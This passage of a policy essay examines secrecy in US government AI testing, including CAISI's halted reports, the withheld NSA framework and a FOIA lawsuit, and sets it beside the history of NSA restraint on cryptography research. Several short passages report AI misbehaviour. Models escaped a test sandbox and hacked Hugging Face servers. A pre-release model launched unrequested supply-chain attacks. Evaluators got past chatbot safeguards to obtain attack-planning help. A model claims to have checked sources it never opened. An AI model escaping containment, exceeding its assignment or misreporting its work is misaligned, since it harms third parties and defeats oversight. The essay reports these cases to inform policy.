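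By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. That month it announced agreements to test unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI (Gold 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). It already had similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Labs also gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards, so that it could measure abilities the usual safeguards would block. The new agreements allowed testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. So some secrecy was already likely before Trump signed anything. CAISI hadn't been fully open before the new agreements either, because its original ones with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

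The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the new order into effect. According to the story, which the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, CAISI kept testing models internally. White House officials also told it to take down the May announcement, the Journal reported. The White House's reply, as the Journal quoted it, praised Cairncross and described AI policy as a joint effort by many agencies. It neither confirmed the instruction nor gave a reason for it.

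People who spoke to the Journal said that Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in testing, and that some officials believed Cairncross was simply taking over work that CAISI already did. The companies don't seem to have asked for the secrecy, and OpenAI was urging the administration to give CAISI more resources and responsibility. This counts against the idea that labs with defense contracts arrange to have unflattering tests kept secret. The immediate trigger seems to have been Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments and banks that spring.

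If the halt was meant to last only until the order was in effect, it should have ended in August, when the 60 days ran out, but it was apparently still in force in November. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported on November 8 that the center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped. Two former officials, also speaking anonymously, told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

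Critics told the AP that findings might now be changed or toned down to suit the tech industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center said the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, while neglecting risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Others saw an advantage in the center being closer to the president, who could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

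The AP's account is slightly too sweeping, because the same center released DualChem, a public chemistry benchmark, in October 2026. The Journal described the June instruction as covering model assessments, so the center may be freer to release tools than findings. A benchmark that anyone can run is useful, but it doesn't replace a report by a government tester who had used an unreleased model with its safeguards reduced, which CAISI was unusually well placed to provide.

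### The framework and the lawsuit

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework was finished. The official wouldn't describe it, saying that information being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the administration didn't plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies. Trump's order doesn't require officials to publish it, but a company that hadn't been invited couldn't find out what the rules were.

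On August 27, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said at a public event that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). He didn't name any companies or confirm that anyone had yet given the NSA an unreleased model. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* adds that the White House had by then told developers it was excluding open-weight models, which anybody can download, from the program.

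Kosiba discussed buying AI as well as testing it, saying that rapid improvement in the newest systems was pushing the NSA to acquire them faster. The NSA is part of the Pentagon and has a history of asking outside researchers, most famously cryptographers, for restraint. A lab that gives the NSA an unreleased model for a safety test is also showing the product to a possible customer, so it has a supplier's usual reason to keep quiet, even about a test it thinks is wrong. This is the closest link between the testing program and the labs' defense business, though nobody has yet reported that it changed what a lab released.

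Protect Democracy asked for the records on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal documents. On September 1 it sued four agencies. The group said it wasn't seeking classified information, and it left the benchmark and its thresholds out of the request. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the criteria for early access, the legal authority for the program, and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which government and industry share information about software flaws.

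Protect Democracy's case for disclosure rests partly on safety research. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during internal testing and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two independent groups had published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Protect Democracy argued that the people now working on fixes can't tell whether the government's framework tests for this kind of failure, or whether their fixes conflict with federal requirements they haven't seen. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House answered that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret and that tests related to national security could contain classified information. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the benchmark, which Protect Democracy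 hadn't asked for, but a less convincing one for withholding the framework.

The first documents arrived quickly. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages from the White House science office, nearly all blacked out. Marcus could learn little from them except that the office's director and the government's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

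On October 30 the government refused to hand over the rest. It did so despite an agreement that it had made with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The fullest account of the refusal is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small news site's summary of the government's letter and index. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page:

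| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31, 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged deliberations and advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24, 2026 | 7 | Privileged deliberations and advice |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying "trusted partners", June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | National security; the same 2015 law; confidential business information |

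The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, but in August a White House official had called the framework unclassified. That official may have been mistaken, or only some passages may be classified. Officials may also have classified the document later. Obama's order allows this even after someone has requested a record, provided that a senior official takes part and reviews each document individually. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

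The 28 messages are in some ways more surprising. The government's explanation is that it drew up the list of partners from confidential customer lists submitted for national security purposes. A company may well have good commercial reasons to keep its customers' names private. But by also citing the national security exemption, the government is claiming that correspondence with AI labs about who may try a commercial model early is at least partly classified. If a court accepts this, classification will extend to ordinary product launches, at companies that may have no military contract for the model.

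### A nuclear filter that came out of secret knowledge

Classified expertise has also produced a tool that people without clearances could use. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in April 2024. In August 2025 the agency and Anthropic announced that they had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories. It tries to distinguish people seeking help with a nuclear weapon from people asking about reactors, cancer treatment or arms control.

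Much of what NNSA's specialists know about dangerous questions is secret, and Anthropic didn't want to give its users' private conversations to the government. NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's technical staff were allowed to see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on more than 300 invented prompts, some dangerous and some harmless, whose correct labels the testers knew in advance.

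The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons-related prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96 percent. These results are good, but the test was small. Even if all 300 prompts had been harmless, zero false alarms would still be statistically compatible with a true rate of about one in a hundred, and Claude handles far more than a few hundred conversations. On real traffic, the classifier did flag some harmless conversations when news from the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons. Anthropic reduced the problem by having a second system review flagged conversations together, in context. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

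Anthropic published these figures and said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Outsiders still can't check whether NNSA's warning signs are the right ones, but they can judge the test design, and another lab could approach NNSA and build its own version. The arrangement worked because NNSA wrote down part of its knowledge in a form it could release. The 2026 order doesn't require the NSA to do anything similar with what it learns from its benchmark.

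### What secrecy does to a test

Testers have a good scientific reason to hide their questions. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web. If a benchmark's questions and answers are online, a model may have memorized them, and its score will then overstate its ability. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real software bugs, and a model has to write a fix for each that passes automatic checks. It was the most widely used coding benchmark when OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026, partly because OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

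When a tester uses a company's ordinary service, every test question passes through the company's computers, and its staff might read it or train a model on it. To keep a benchmark classified, testers would have to run the model in a government-controlled facility, or at least on approved systems. That may be one reason CAISI's May agreements provided for classified environments.

OpenAI's other finding supports the opposite conclusion. Its auditors examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 percent, about 82 problems or a sixth of the whole benchmark, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Software developers had screened all of those problems before the benchmark came out in 2024, and researchers around the world had used it since. In 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark it had recommended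 as a replacement. Scale AI, which built SWE-bench Pro, published some of the problems and kept the rest private, so outsiders can look for mistakes only in the published ones.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a closer parallel to a classified benchmark, because Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps most of its very difficult math problems unpublished. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Professional mathematicians had written those problems with great care, and there is little reason to expect fewer errors in hacking tasks, which depend on complicated simulated networks.

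Errors matter more when a score triggers a decision. Suppose the government treats a model as a covered frontier model if it completes 60 of 100 tasks, but 15 of the tasks are broken and cannot be completed. A model that can do 65 percent of the working tasks will complete about 55. It would have met the threshold on a sound test, but instead it reaches the public without the extra scrutiny. Other faults would raise scores. If a task can be completed through a shortcut the designers overlooked, a fairly weak model might score high, and its maker would face a needless delay.

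The NSA could find and fix such faults by itself. It employs many people who know how to break into computers, and it may well design these tasks better than anyone outside. But Epoch announced its correction, so readers knew to discount the older scores. If the NSA corrected a classified benchmark, nobody outside the program would learn that earlier decisions had rested on bad questions. A lab could dispute its score only if officials had shown it enough of the test. Some people have proposed letting independent assessors with clearances examine the benchmark, which would help.

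Models can memorize published test questions, which is a reason to keep the questions private, but not the rules of the testing program. A private benchmark such as FrontierMath can do this without classification. Whether to publish results and thresholds is harder to decide. A lab that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a detailed report on a model's hacking skills might help criminals choose which model to use. But labs already publish fairly detailed results of this kind, and an agency could do the same while leaving out the working attacks.

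### Security testers who still publish

The United Kingdom is the most useful comparison. Its AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a government body that tests many of the same models for many of the same dangers, including hacking and chemical and biological weapons. It also withholds some information. When it first published results, in May 2024, it identified five models by color codes instead of names and kept its chemistry and biology questions private. Since then it has become more specific about which models it tested.

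In September 2026 the institute reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assignment. The rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent. This is about as sensitive as AI testing gets, but the institute published the numbers the same month that OpenAI began to release the model. The result is more informative about alignment than a pure capability score because it concerns behavior as well as skill.

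The British institute's reports are evidence against the idea that security testing has to be secret, but they don't prove that the NSA could safely publish its own. The institute chooses what to publish, and outsiders can't tell how much it withholds. It also depends on the labs' goodwill for early access, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) did something similar in the same autumn. Its investigators tried to get help with planning attacks from Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They got past the safeguards of all four and obtained usable information from each in under 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO finished its report on October 16 and released it on November 18. It withheld the prompts and methods that had worked and didn't say which system had produced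 which result. It also published, and accepted, Anthropic's objection that there were too few trials for statistical significance. GAO works for Congress, so the White House can't tell it to stop publishing, which may explain the difference from CAISI better than anything about the subject matter does.

The American framework could also affect British testing. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The Astra report suggests that it hadn't stopped them from sharing with Britain by September. If it ever did, the British institute would lose the early access that such reports depend on, and Americans would lose one of the few government assessments of their own companies' models that they can still read.

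## Voluntary restraint in cryptography, 1977 to 2026

An agency can also keep research out of print by asking researchers not to publish it. A request needs no statute, contract or classification stamp, and the researcher has no decision to appeal. The NSA tried this in the late 1970s and 1980s with academic cryptographers, who study how to make and break codes. In December 2026 newspapers reported that it had made a similar request to OpenAI and Anthropic. Cryptography also offers unusually good evidence of what secrecy achieves, because governments have since released several findings they once kept secret.

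### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

Until the mid-1970s, governments did nearly all the serious research on codes. Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to agree beforehand on a key, the secret number that scrambles and unscrambles the text. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford showed in *New Directions in Cryptography* how two strangers could agree on a key even if someone was tapping their line. Within a year, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT had designed RSA, which lets anyone scramble a message with a published key but lets only the recipient read it. Both are forms of public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic.

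On July 7, 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Diffie and Hellman's paper. He wrote as an ordinary member and didn't mention that he worked for the NSA. He warned that the society's journals and conferences might be violating the arms-export rules, which covered encryption as well as guns and missiles. He suggested that the society review the situation because "these modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect." The NSA said he had acted on his own initiative.

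Meyer's letter had no legal force, but for a few months it worked. MIT had offered a free report on RSA to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and thousands of people had asked for one. The university held back the reports while its lawyers considered the export rules. That October, two of Hellman's students were due to present papers at an IEEE conference at Cornell. Stanford's lawyer was confident about defending a professor in court but less sure about defending students, so Hellman presented their papers for them.

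The government prosecuted no one. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded in a memo that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they stopped Americans from publishing their ideas about cryptography. Few researchers knew this at the time, because the memo became public only two years later.

The NSA had a stronger legal position with inventors, because it could ask the Patent Office for a secrecy order. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received one for an encryption device. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle received another that month for the Phasorphone, a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and CB radios. Both went to the press, and Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and the Seattle group's in October. Bobby Inman, who had become the NSA's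 director in 1977, blamed the Davida order on a mistake at a lower level of the agency.

In the summer of 1980, the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would not pay for part of his proposed research because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. Adleman objected that the agency might then control what he could publish. His worry had a legal basis, since the government can classify work it has paid for. After he complained publicly, the foundation agreed to fund the research itself.

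### The review scheme of 1981

By then Inman was looking for an arrangement that researchers would accept. He had argued publicly since 1979 that open work on cryptography could harm national security by helping foreign governments protect their messages and read American ones. At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Baum co-chaired the group, and its members included Davida, Hellman and the NSA's general counsel.

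The NSA would have preferred a law that required authors to submit some papers for review. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial instead. The NSA would tell researchers and publishers which topics concerned it and invite authors to send in manuscripts before publication. If it objected to a passage, it would explain why as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could take the paper to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors could refuse to submit a paper, and those who submitted one could ignore the advice of both the NSA and the committee and publish it unchanged.

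Davida was the only member to dissent. He thought restraints would drive people out of the field just as businesses and hospitals were moving private records onto computers and needed good encryption to protect them. He expected Americans to fall behind because researchers abroad would carry on. He also doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary once the NSA had grown used to it. He thought the agency should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else rather than slowing them down.

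No complete public record of the scheme's results seems to exist. Accounts from the time suggest that some authors submitted papers and that the NSA seldom objected, but they don't include a reliable count of papers reviewed or changed. Any such count would also miss papers that researchers decided not to write. Academic cryptography still grew quickly through the 1980s. Researchers started an annual open conference in Santa Barbara in 1981 and an international association soon afterward.

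A request had more effect on a company. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose papers Hellman had presented at Cornell, was working for Xerox and had designed two fast ciphers (fixed procedures for scrambling data with a key). Xerox showed his paper to the NSA and agreed to its request not to publish. Someone who already had a copy gave it to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet that summer. The government took no action against Gilmore, and Merkle presented the work at a conference the next year. The AI labs' position is much more like that of Xerox, which sold equipment to the government and needed export licenses, than that of Davida, who could rely on tenure and a sympathetic chancellor.

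The NSA did not always favor secrecy. In January 1987 the Army obtained a secrecy order on a method for proving one's identity, which Shamir and two colleagues had invented in Israel and already described in lectures. The government dropped the order within days, reportedly after the NSA intervened on the researchers' side.

### Public-key cryptography in Britain

The British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered public-key cryptography before the Americans did. James Ellis, one of its engineers, argued in a secret paper of January 1970 that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a key, but he had no practical way to do it. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the agency, worked out what was essentially RSA. Early in 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a method close to the one that Diffie and Hellman would publish. GCHQ acknowledged this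 work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

Outsiders therefore caught up with Ellis in about seven years, with Cocks in less than four and with Williamson in less than three, without any hint that a solution existed. Diffie and Hellman also saw that the same mathematics could produce digital signatures, which prove who wrote a document. The papers GCHQ has released don't contain that idea. Software companies now use digital signatures to show that an update is genuine.

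Secrecy may have served GCHQ reasonably well, because a few years' delay can be valuable to an agency that reads other countries' messages. But GCHQ made little use of the discovery itself, because computers of the time were slow and its staff did not have the outside engineers and businesses who later found uses for the method. By keeping the discovery secret, Britain gave up the credit and several years of possible development, and others soon made the same discovery independently.

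### The secret behind DES

IBM and the NSA kept a different discovery secret for much longer. In the early 1970s the US government asked for a standard cipher to protect unclassified data, and IBM proposed the design that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES scrambles each block of data in 16 rounds. Each round uses eight tables, called S-boxes, to replace small groups of bits with other bits. IBM published the tables but not the full reasons for choosing them. Some academics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness that only it could exploit.

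Eli Biham and Adi Shamir came across the real reason around 1990, when they published differential cryptanalysis. In this attack, the attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks at how the outputs differ. If the S-boxes make some output differences more likely than others, the attacker can gradually work out the key from the pattern. The attack was very effective against several other ciphers, but impractical against DES, where it needed about 2 to the power of 47 chosen messages, more than a hundred trillion. When Biham and Shamir altered DES's S-boxes even slightly, the cipher usually became much weaker.

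Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained why in 1994. His team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM agreed not to publish its design criteria, because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers and weakened the United States' advantage over other countries. The Senate Intelligence Committee had already reported in 1978 that the NSA had indirectly helped with the S-boxes and had not tampered with the design, but few critics were convinced while the reasons for the design were secret.

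This is the best case for restraint in the history of cryptography. DES protected all its users from an attack that hardly anyone knew about, and the attack stayed secret for about 16 years. But the secrecy harmed other designers, who didn't know to defend against it. The Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and differential cryptanalysis broke its standard eight-round version with at most a few thousand chosen messages. NTT's customers had been relying on a cipher with a flaw that IBM's designers could have found.

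The secret knowledge was also incomplete. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that needed fewer messages to break DES, and IBM doesn't seem to have chosen the tables to resist it. Critics working in the open were also right about the cipher's most obvious weakness, its key of only 56 bits. The Senate committee found that the NSA had persuaded IBM that this was long enough. Diffie and Hellman warned in 1977 that a machine costing about $20 million could try every key in a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a key-searching machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours.

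### Skipjack and its reviewers

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting police with legal authority listen in. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key in escrow, split between two agencies. The chip used Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and classified. Since the public could not examine it, officials invited five outside experts to do so: Ernest Brickell, Dorothy Denning, Stephen Kent, David Maher and Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES.

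The experts who reviewed the Skipjack cipher are an early example of cleared reviewers, people from outside a program who receive security clearances to check it. They met at the NSA in June, studied the design and the agency's own analysis, and ran some tests of their own. In July they reported no significant risk of anyone finding a shortcut through the cipher, and estimated that trying every key would remain impractical for 30 to 40 years. They believed Skipjack would stay strong even if its design became public, although they accepted the government's reasons for keeping it secret. Since they had only about a month, they relied heavily on work the NSA had already done.

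In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the escrow system around the cipher. Each encrypted message carried a 128-bit field that police needed to recover the key. The receiving chip refused to decrypt a message unless the field passed a check, but the check was only 16 bits long. Someone could therefore generate random fields until one passed, which Blaze estimated would take about 65,000 attempts on average, or some 42 minutes on his equipment. The receiving chip would then decrypt the message, but police could not use the field to recover the key. Blaze did this work with a prototype card that the NSA had lent him to test, and he didn't need access to the secret cipher.

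The five reviewers had not been wrong, since their July report covered only the cipher. They had promised a later report on the wider system, but it seems never to have appeared. Officials could truthfully say that independent experts had approved Skipjack, and a reader might easily have taken that as approval of the whole Clipper chip.

The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, so anyone could check the reviewers' work. Biham, Shamir and three colleagues quickly showed that deleting three of the cipher's 320 exclusive-or operations, a basic way of combining bits, made it weak. The next year Biham, Alex Biryukov and Shamir published an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds that was slightly faster than trying every key. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher, so the cleared reviewers were right about its strength. But open analysis showed that its security margin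 was thin, which would matter to an engineer deciding whether to use Skipjack for another 20 years.

### Anthropic's papers of 2026

AI models have since become good enough at mathematics to make discoveries of this kind themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, an experimental digital signature system that was a candidate for a US standard. HAWK is a form of post-quantum cryptography, intended to resist quantum computers, which could in principle break RSA. According to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, its model Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics, working partly on its own with occasional human guidance. Users would have to double the size of HAWK's keys to restore its security, which would remove much of its appeal.

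HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition. One of them, Léo Ducas, a professor at Leiden University, told the university (2026) that HAWK had succeeded in getting people to test a new idea seriously. Hardly anyone was using HAWK, so open publication did little harm, and it kept a weak design out of the standard.

On November 30 Anthropic published four more papers, on standards that people do use. The papers concern lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems appear to be very hard even for quantum computers, so the US government has based two of its post-quantum standards on them: ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. Both standards use structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes the computations faster.

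One of the papers describes a quantum method, found by an unreleased Claude model, that attacks some of the underlying problems faster than any earlier method, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Older methods are still much faster at the key sizes in use. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices.

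Outside cryptographers had time to check this. Anthropic shared the findings privately with several of them on November 16, two weeks before publication, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. It also sent drafts to the US government. A new panel of 21 independent researchers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published its own assessment on the day the papers came out. It found that breaking today's standards with the new method would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The panel expected other researchers to improve the attack, but advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards and to use systems that let them replace a cipher quickly.

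Two weeks of partial secrecy led to alarming rumors. Researchers began to hear about the result after a workshop at MIT in mid-November. On Friday, November 27, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major breakthrough was coming but that it wouldn't endanger systems in use. That Sunday, an Anthropic security engineer posted a link to the review group's website, and people began to speculate that AI had broken modern encryption. On Monday, Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, reassured cryptocurrency owners himself. He later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" to develop.

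Anthropic could probably have prevented much of this by saying on Friday that no system in use was at risk. The delay still seems reasonable, because it let outsiders check a difficult proof before the public had to judge it. The MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan thought the research was plainly good. He told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, since nothing else would make us trust it more.

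### The discoveries that remain secret

Two days later, in an advisory on December 2, the NSA said AI companies had told it about other findings "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use." It urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum standards immediately. It did not name the companies or the affected systems.

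The same day, the NSA issued a calmer joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA, the Homeland Security cybersecurity agency. The three agencies had consulted the companies and judged that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. The two statements are compatible, because a weakness that is harmless today may still matter a great deal to someone whose messages have to stay secret for 20 years. As the NSA pointed out, adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

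It isn't completely certain that these findings differ from the ones Anthropic published. *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* (Sabin, 2026) noted that the NSA hadn't said whether they went beyond what was already public. But an unnamed US official told The Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official wouldn't say which companies had reported it, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond to the Journal's questions.

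The NSA's technical guidance fits the official's account. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged, which would be odd if Anthropic's lattice papers had prompted it. The NSA told operators to find and remove several older methods that the government has never approved for such networks, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had broken them, so readers could not tell whether it was hinting at a break or doing routine maintenance.

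Some companies know more than the public does. Late on December 2, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly endorsed the government's advice. The Associated Press story *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, carried by WPXI, reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had been "briefed on something", that it was a big deal, and that he couldn't yet give all the details. Cloudflare had a practical need to know because it handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, but a hospital that runs its own servers has the same need and did not get a briefing.

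Edoardo Persichetti, an outside cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that he was fairly surprised to see the warning. But neither he nor the review group could check this discovery as the group had checked the lattice papers, because they had nothing to review. Before the papers appeared, two House Democrats had asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

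### What the NSA reportedly asked for

On December 3 The New York Times reported, based on anonymous sources, that the NSA had recently asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team cooperating closely with the agency. Techkoll's *NSA bad Open AI och Anthropic pausa kryptografiforskning, enligt New York Times* (2026), an AI-written and human-edited Swedish article, relays the Times report from a summary on the news aggregator Techmeme. Techkoll adds that, according to the Financial Times, breakthroughs at the two companies had prompted the NSA's warning but had not compromised RSA-2048, a widely used form of RSA.

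The retellings differ on what the NSA requested. In Techkoll's version, it wanted a pause, with any remaining work left to the small team. In Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026), a Turkish newspaper story that credits the Financial Times and other outlets, it asked the companies either to pause or to limit the work to small teams. The difference matters because a company that stopped would learn nothing new about how well its models break codes, while one that kept a small team would learn this and tell mainly the NSA.

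Sabah said on December 4 that neither the agencies nor the companies had confirmed any of this. No public reply from OpenAI or Anthropic had surfaced by then, and the eight companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause. It is unclear whether either company agreed, how long a pause would last, or whether "cryptography research" would include tests of a model's code-breaking ability. The NSA's actions in the 1980s make such a request plausible but don't confirm the report.

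If the report is accurate, the agency has a better argument than it had in 1977. Public-key cryptography mostly helped people protect their own messages, whereas a new attack on a cipher in use helps them read someone else's. Replacing a cipher also takes years. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems set up keys, until the end of 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 for most of the rest. Publishing a practical attack now would expose every system that hadn't yet changed.

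The history of public-key cryptography and DES suggests that a pause would delay rediscovery, but nobody could know for how long. Outsiders working without AI rediscovered GCHQ's secrets within a few years and IBM's after about 16. If a model at one company can find a weakness, a rival's model may find it soon afterward, perhaps in a country where companies would not follow the NSA's requests. A pause makes most sense if the government uses it to replace the vulnerable systems quickly. It makes much less sense as a lasting arrangement, because defenders who haven't been told would remain exposed to anyone who made the same discovery.

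### What carries over to alignment research

The NSA's reported request is about code-breaking, and nothing in the reports suggests that the agency asked either company to hold back alignment or interpretability research. The request could still affect evaluation research. According to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic described its lattice papers as part of its "ongoing work on evaluating our models". If Anthropic accepted a pause, it might stop publishing a kind of evaluation result that it published twice in 2026.

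Even that would be weak evidence that defense work makes safety research secret. Anthropic reportedly received the same request as OpenAI, although OpenAI has a contract for classified networks and Anthropic was then shut out of contracts with the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. The NSA seems to have approached both companies because of what their models had discovered. A military contract would make such a request harder to refuse, but a company without one can also have reasons to agree. The Commerce Department had made Anthropic suspend two models in June, and any company would want to avoid being blamed for exposing the world's bank records.

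The small team could matter more than the pause. If the company's researchers work closely with the NSA, they may use the agency's secret information, or the agency may direct their work. The results might then count as government work, which officials can classify. An alignment team that accepted a similar partnership would run the same risk. Its voluntary cooperation could lead to legal restrictions even if its company never signed a contract to deploy its models.

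Most of the reasons for restraint in cryptography do not apply to AI safety research. Someone who learns to break a cipher can attack every system that relies on it, and the owners may need years to switch. Most alignment findings do not expose systems in this way. If a researcher shows that a model claims to have checked sources it never opened, users can protect themselves the same day by checking the sources. A technique for detecting deception helps the people who run a model much more than it helps anyone attack it. Working methods for getting past a model's safeguards are the findings most like a broken cipher, but a lab can often block them within days on a model it hosts.

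A secret alignment finding might also stay secret for longer than GCHQ's work did. Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group could rediscover that work using only mathematics, but an interpretability researcher usually needs access to the model. Outsiders cannot discover a failure that shows up only in an unreleased model or a military version. Rival labs with similar models might discover it, and staff who change jobs take ideas with them. But labs that had all accepted the same request for secrecy would not publish what they found either.

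Skipjack is a mixed precedent for letting a few cleared experts check secret AI work. The five reviewers had a fixed cipher, a fairly precise question and known attacks to try, and they got the answer right. Alignment researchers have no comparable standard for deciding that a model is safe, and the model may change several times a year. A panel could test the model carefully and still overlook a problem in the software around it, much as the flaw Blaze found lay outside what the Skipjack panel reported on.

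Informal requests for secrecy are as hard to count in AI safety research as in cryptography. The Patent Office can count its secrecy orders because each one leaves a file, but a request may be no more than a phone call. If the NSA asked a lab to keep an alignment result to itself and the lab agreed, there might be no marking on the paper and no document for a court to order released. The public learned of Xerox's agreement in 1989 because someone leaked Merkle's paper, and of the reported request in 2026 because people talked to journalists.

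## Safety work inside secret nuclear programs

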